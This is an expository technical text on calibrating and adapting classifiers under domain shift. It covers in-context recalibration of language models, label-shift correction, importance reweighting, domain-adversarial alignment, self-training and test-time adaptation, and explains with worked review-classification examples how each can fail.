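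When a language model classifies text using a few labelled examples in its prompt, those examples can also serve as a small calibration set. Dhar and colleagues have the model predict each example's label from the examples before it, then compare the prediction with the true label. If the model is often confident and wrong on the examples, its confidence on the new text should probably be lower.

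The simplest version fits one temperature to these predictions. The researchers also trained a small network, CalibFormer, to make the correction. For each example, it receives the two highest probabilities and three numbers describing how well the model did on the previous example. It then estimates the chance that the next prediction is right. They trained it on the outputs of three language models on ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks.

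With randomly chosen examples, CalibFormer reduced the average calibration error from 25.7% to 7.2% for Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Sentiment was among the training tasks but not the test tasks, so the closest available results are from the Amazon review task described earlier:

| Model | No recalibration | One temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 15.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
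| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.2% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7.8% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 4.9% | 7.0% | 5.4% |

Both methods made Qwen slightly worse, since its confidence was already fairly accurate and a few examples give only a rough estimate of the correction.

In these tests, the examples and the new texts come from the same dataset. If a bookshop puts labelled electronics reviews in the prompt and then classifies book reviews, the examples have the same weakness as any other calibration set drawn from the source data. Labelled book reviews would be better, and even a dozen could help.

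### Choosing by the data at hand

Someone with no data from the target domain should start from a pretrained model if possible. For a single image network, the best-supported choice is temperature scaling on a calibration set that includes about 10% unrelated images. For an ensemble, it is to scale each member with its own temperature before averaging, without using unrelated images. Either choice leaves a margin for an unknown shift, but a recalibrated confidence of 0.95 still doesn't mean 95% of such predictions will be right on the new data. No comparable study supports adding unrelated texts to the calibration set of a sentiment or subjectivity classifier.

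A user who knows what kind of shift has occurred can use unlabelled target data to make a more specific correction. For covariate shift, an option listed in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) is importance weighting, the method described earlier for estimating accuracy. The user fits the temperature on the weighted source examples. Label shift needs a correction based on the new class proportions. Neither correction works for white dogs that have no counterpart in the source data.

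The user can also estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new batch and choose the temperature that makes average confidence equal to that estimate. Any error in the estimate carries over, so an estimate that is 8 points too high leaves the classifier overconfident by 8 points on average.

A few hundred random target labels are more useful than any of these methods because they let you measure the overconfidence directly. Suppose the classifier whose score is always 3 or −3 gets 195 of 300 target reviews right, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 70%. The matching temperatures range widely, from 7.7 to 3.5, but the confidence they give varies only from about 0.60 to 0.70. The original confidence of 0.95 and the 0.82 from the source temperature are both clearly too high.

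When few labels are available, a method with one or two adjustable parameters is safer than a flexible one. Dhar and colleagues compared isotonic regression with CalibFormer when both had to work from prompt examples, and found calibration errors of 11.1% for isotonic regression and 5.4% for CalibFormer. They attribute the gap to isotonic regression's need for more data.

The user should also compare the error rates for each predicted label before choosing a single temperature. In the earlier test on social media posts, Mixtral's confident "negative" labels were often wrong, but its confident "positive" labels almost never were. A single temperature would lower the confidence of both labels, although only the confidence in "negative" labels was too high. Platt scaling can adjust the two labels differently, and it may also correct some labels by moving the boundary between them.

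## Adapting a classifier to a new domain

Domain adaptation can correct a classifier's wrong predictions, most of which recalibration leaves unchanged. Every adaptation method relies on something being the same in both domains. When it isn't, adaptation can make the classifier more confident in its errors.

### Correcting for new class proportions

A classifier's predicted labels can reveal the true class proportions, even if many of the labels are wrong. Suppose that on held-back source reviews, a sentiment classifier labels 90% of the positive reviews "positive", but also 20% of the negative ones. In the target domain, it labels 34% of all reviews "positive". If q is the true share of positive reviews there, then

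0.34 = 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.20. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this calculation to any number of classes. It uses only predicted labels, so it works even with an inaccurate or badly calibrated classifier.

The user can then update the confidences with the odds formula for label shift. If half of the source reviews were positive, a confidence of 0.9 in "positive" drops to 0.69. A confidence of 0.7 drops to 0.37, which changes the label to "negative". Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier, weighting each positive source review by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and each negative one by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.

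The method requires that the inputs of each class look the same in both domains, that every class in the target domain occur in the training data, and that the classifier's outputs differ between classes. A weak classifier gives a noisy estimate. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the 34% changes the estimate by 1.4 points. If the classifier labelled 60% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones "positive", the same error would change it by 10 points. When the proportions haven't changed, this noise can make a good classifier worse, so the researchers suggest testing for a shift before correcting it.

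They report accurate estimates and better predictions on digits and small images, but they simulated the label shift, so the first condition held by design. In practice, the meaning of the label may also change.

Suppose the bookshop has 1,000 new reviews, of which 200 give four or five stars, 280 give three, and 520 give one or two. The classifier learned to treat three stars as negative, but the shop now counts them as positive, so the true share of positive reviews is 48%. The texts are the same, so the classifier still labels 340 reviews "positive" and the estimated share is still 20%. The correction then makes the classifier more confident in every "negative" label, raising a confidence of 0.9, for example, to 0.97. Of the 660 reviews labelled "negative", 20 give four or five stars and, say, 172 give three, so 29% of these labels are wrong by the new definition, compared with 3% by the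 old one.

Lipton and colleagues propose checking the label-shift assumption by weighting the source examples by class and comparing their inputs with those in the target domain. The bookshop would pass this check, because only its definition has changed. They call their correction one of the first things to try even when the assumption doesn't hold. That seems too optimistic unless the user has some target labels to test the result.

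### Reweighting inputs

If the mix of inputs has changed but their correct labels have not, the user can retrain with more weight on the source examples that resemble the target data. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers of source and target examples can supply the weights:

weight = P(target given x) / P(source given x)

If the domain classifier gives a source review a 0.8 probability of coming from the target domain, the review gets a weight of 4. At a probability of 0.98, the weight is 49.

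A few large weights can dominate the result. Suppose 990 source reviews have a weight of 0.5 and ten have a weight of 50. Those ten make up half of the total weight, and one wrong label among them does as much harm as a hundred among the others. In *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2020) derive an upper limit on the squared error of such weights that grows with roughly the fourth power of the largest weight. They make the weights less extreme by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the ten reviews' share drops from 50% to 9%, but the weighted data then match the target domain less closely.

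Reweighting cannot make up for missing examples. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* lecture slides require that the source cover every kind of input in the target and that the labelling rule be the same in both. A source with no white dogs fails the first requirement. Reweighting may even make the errors worse, because the source pictures most like white dogs are of light-coloured cats, and giving those pictures more weight strengthens the association between a light coat and the label "cat".

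Words whose sentiment reverses between domains violate the second requirement. If "lightweight" is common in film reviews, laptop reviews containing it get more weight, and the classifier associates the word even more strongly with praise.

### Making the two domains look alike

A network can also learn features that look the same in both domains. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-part network that does this. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. A label predictor learns to classify the labelled source examples from those numbers, and a domain classifier learns to tell from them whether an input came from the source or the target.

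Training adjusts the feature extractor to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. It hinders the domain classifier by reversing the sign of that classifier's training signal before it reaches the feature extractor. With electronics and book reviews, a feature that responds to "battery" helps identify the domain, so training discourages it. A feature that responds to "would buy again" helps predict sentiment in both domains and can stay.

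Ganin and colleagues report better results than the previous best method on a benchmark of Amazon reviews, and large improvements on some image tasks. An early version of the method, in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014), had already outperformed a standard network on a sentiment benchmark. Both results predate large pretrained language models, and alignment may help those models less.

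The idea comes from a limit on the target error that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove for classifiers with two labels:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + sampling allowance + λ

- **Source error** is the share of source inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- **Distance** measures how differently classifiers of the chosen type behave in the two domains. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Half the distance is the largest gap that any pair can produce.
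- **The sampling allowance** covers the error from estimating the distance with a limited number of unlabelled examples, and it shrinks as that number grows.
- **λ** is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach.

If these terms are 0.08, 0.10 (already halved), 0.02 and 0.05, the target error is at most 25%. The limit applies only to the error rate, so most of the errors could still be confident even when the limit is low.

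Researchers usually approximate the distance between two domains by training a classifier to tell their examples apart. If its error rate is e, the approximation is 2(1 − 2e), which gives 1.6 for an error rate of 10% and 0 for random guessing, where the error rate is 50%. Alignment methods are meant to lower this number while keeping the source error low.

Calculating λ, the lowest combined error that one classifier can achieve on the source and target domains, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible for Amazon reviews because one classifier could give positive words a high weight whatever the product. Words whose sentiment depends on the product, such as "lightweight", increase λ. Aligning the domains' features can also increase λ, which is a greater problem.

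### Successful alignment, wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with inputs that are single numbers. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 "positive" makes no errors in either domain.

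Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can tell them apart. But source inputs above 0.5 are positive, while target inputs above 0.5 are negative. Any label a classifier gives to a number is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%. A classifier with a source error of 2% has a target error of 98%. The source error and the distance between the domains are both close to zero, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

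After alignment, the classifier's confidence does not show that its labels are wrong. Aligned target inputs have the same features as source inputs, so they get the same confidences. If confidence averages 0.98 on the source, it also averages 0.98 on the target, where only 2% of the predicted labels are right. A two-sample test on the classifier's probabilities would find no shift.

That example is extreme, but a change in class proportions causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose half of the source reviews are positive but only 20% of the target reviews are. With perfectly aligned features, the classifier labels the same share of reviews "positive" in both domains. If its source error is 2%, that share is at least 48%, so at least 28% of the target reviews are negative but labeled "positive". Zhao and colleagues prove a more general but looser lower bound on error, and recommend aligning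 the class proportions as well. Someone planning to align features should therefore estimate the target class proportions first.

They also trained Ganin and colleagues' network to adapt between three digit datasets with different class proportions. In all four tests they plot, target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten training iterations and then gradually fell. Source accuracy kept rising, so a user who watched only source accuracy would have trained for too long.

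In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), alignment does worse than guessing on a problem that ordinary source training solves. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the accuracy in this example as at most 20%. According to *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020), alignment helps only if the domains become similar enough to outweigh the rise in λ, which nobody can guarantee in practice. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes the added error as unobservable. These papers argue only that alignment can fail, and good benchmark results show that it often helps, but a user without target labels can't tell whether it has.

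### Self-training on confident predictions

In self-training, the classifier labels the target data, and the user retrains it on the predictions above a confidence cut-off as if they were true labels. The classifier can learn new words this way. For a sentiment classifier trained on electronics reviews, "plotless" probably never appeared in the training data. But many film reviews that use the word also call the film boring, so the classifier confidently labels them negative. Retraining on those reviews teaches it to associate "plotless" with negative sentiment.

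A filter that keeps only confident predictions also keeps confident errors. Suppose the source data include 100 short reviews in which "lightweight" is the only informative word, and 90 of them are positive. A classifier trained on these data labels such reviews "positive" with confidence 0.90. The target data contain 100 similar film reviews, of which only 10 are positive. With a cut-off of 0.85, all 100 enter the training data as "positive", 90 of them wrongly.

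The classifier has now been trained on 200 such reviews, 190 of them labelled "positive", and its confidence rises to 0.95. After another batch of 100, 290 of the 300 are labelled "positive" and its confidence is 0.97, but it is still right on only 10% of these film reviews. A cut-off of 0.92 would have kept them out of the first round, but it would not have kept out reviews containing a reversed word with a larger weight.

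Test-time adaptation applies a similar idea while the classifier is in use. One widely used method, Tent, adjusts a network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values, to lower the entropy of its predictions on each new batch. This tends to make the predictions more confident whether or not they are right.

*Learning with Calibration* (2025) describes another method, SHOT, which keeps the final classification layer fixed and adjusts the feature extractor using the network's own labels. Making every prediction more confident can lead the network to give all inputs the same label. To prevent this, SHOT also rewards variety in the labels across a batch, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026). This could cause errors if one class dominates the target data, because it pushes the predictions towards an even split.

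### Higher accuracy, worse calibration

Wang and colleagues compared several adaptation methods on Office-Home, a set of art, clip art, product pictures and photographs in 65 categories. The newest method was more accurate than the unadapted network but had a higher calibration error. An adapted classifier can therefore be more accurate than the original and still make more confident errors, as in the earlier example where accuracy rose from 80% to 85%.

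Recent studies of test-time adaptation confirm the pattern for images. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent tripled calibration error on small images with added noise. The error grew steadily as Tent kept updating the model, even though the type of noise stayed the same.

The same problem affects vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with a short text prompt for each label. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompts for each picture to lower the entropy of the predictions on several altered copies of it. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) finds that this drives the model towards overconfidence, regardless of the uncertainty about the picture.

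But adaptation doesn't have to worsen calibration. In *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe that such models are well calibrated before tuning, and use this to correct their confidence afterwards. On variants of ImageNet, their full method lowered the average calibration error of prompt tuning from 11.90% to 5.38% and raised accuracy from 60.74% to 62.95%. The method also combines predictions from weakly and strongly altered copies of each image, so the gains don't come from recalibration alone. Choi and colleagues also report better accuracy and calibration after replacing the entropy objective.

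### Recalibrating after adaptation

A temperature fitted on source data may not suit the target data after adaptation either. Wang and colleagues propose fitting it on source examples weighted by their resemblance to the target, with the shrunken weights described earlier and a further correction to reduce noise. They tested this on adapted sentiment classifiers for four kinds of Amazon product. The table shows calibration errors on the target domain:

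| Source to target | Not recalibrated | Temperature from source labels | Wang and colleagues' method | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics to kitchen | 23.0% | 6.2% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Books to electronics | 15.2% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Electronics to books | 11.3% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Kitchen to books | 13.1% | 16.5% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Average of all 12 pairs | 16.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 2.2% |

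The ordinary source temperature improved calibration on eight of the twelve pairs and worsened it on the other four, which are exactly the moves from electronics or kitchen products to books or DVDs. This may be partly because people review a kettle and a novel in very different terms, but that can't be the whole explanation, since calibration improved on the moves in the opposite direction.

The table includes no unadapted classifiers, so it doesn't show whether adaptation caused the miscalibration. The evidence that adaptation itself worsens calibration comes from image classifiers.

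The last column is the most useful for deciding whether to pay for labels. The best method without target labels left more than twice the average error of a temperature fitted with them. On nine Office-Home pairs with one alignment method, the average error was 26.8% without recalibration, 16.8% with a source temperature, 13.5% with the method of Wang and colleagues, and 6.2% with target labels. An earlier method that weights source examples averaged 19.8%, so weighting can do worse than a source temperature.

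### Labelling a small target sample instead

Labels from the target domain can be used for training as well as recalibration. Ben-David and colleagues study classifiers that minimise a mixture of the two error rates:

α × target error + (1 − α) × source error

Suppose a shop has 100 labelled book reviews and 10,000 labelled electronics reviews. With α = 0.5, each book review counts a hundred times as much as each electronics review. With α = 0.01, every review counts about the same, so the book reviews have almost no influence.

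In tests on Amazon reviews with clothing as the target, intermediate values of α worked better than using only source data, using only target data or weighting all reviews equally. The best α rose with the number of target labels. Sources less like the target gave higher error rates.

With enough target labels, source data stop helping. For a classifier with 1,600 word features and a distance between domains typical of their reviews, the researchers calculate that this happens at about 3,130 target labels. Above that number, in theory, it is better to ignore the source data, however plentiful they are. The researchers derived the figure from a theoretical limit rather than measuring it, and it would be different for a pretrained language model.

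A few hundred labels are also enough to expose some of the failures described above. If the shop in the three-star example labelled 300 random reviews by its new definition, it would find about 144 positive ones, or 48% give or take 6 points. The estimate of 20% from predicted labels is far outside that range, so the shop would know not to apply the correction. Someone who labelled twenty film reviews containing "lightweight" would find about 18 negative ones, which is enough reason to keep the rest out of self-training. When these labels can be obtained, it is usually better to collect them before choosing an adaptation method.

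### Checking an adapted classifier before use

The basic check is to run the original and adapted classifiers on the same random sample of labelled target data. Those labels should not have been used for training, fitting a temperature or deciding when to stop training. The comparison should cover accuracy, overconfidence and the confident-error rate for each predicted label, because adaptation can improve accuracy while making overconfidence and confident-error rates worse.

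With only two classes, comparing the classifiers' accuracy can require less labeling. Only inputs on which the two classifiers disagree can affect the difference in accuracy, and exactly one classifier is right on each of them. Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 reviews, and the user labels a random 200 of those 1,000. If the adapted classifier is right on 130 and the original on 70, the adapted one leads by 60 in 200, which corresponds to about 300 more correct labels in the full batch, a gain of 3 percentage points.

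This shortcut misses every error that both classifiers make, which would include those on the film reviews in the self-training example. The user therefore also needs to label some confident predictions that the two agree on.

A rise in confidence on inputs whose predicted label did not change is a warning sign that can be detected without labels. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) compares confidence on these inputs before and after test-time adaptation. Accuracy on them cannot change, so a rise in average confidence from 0.80 to 0.92, for example, is justified only if the original classifier was underconfident. A small labelled sample can show whether it was.

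A classifier that adapts during use can pass all these checks and get worse later, as Tent did on the noisy pictures. Its operator should keep a frozen copy of the original, regularly label a fresh random sample, and switch back to the original if the adapted version no longer does better.
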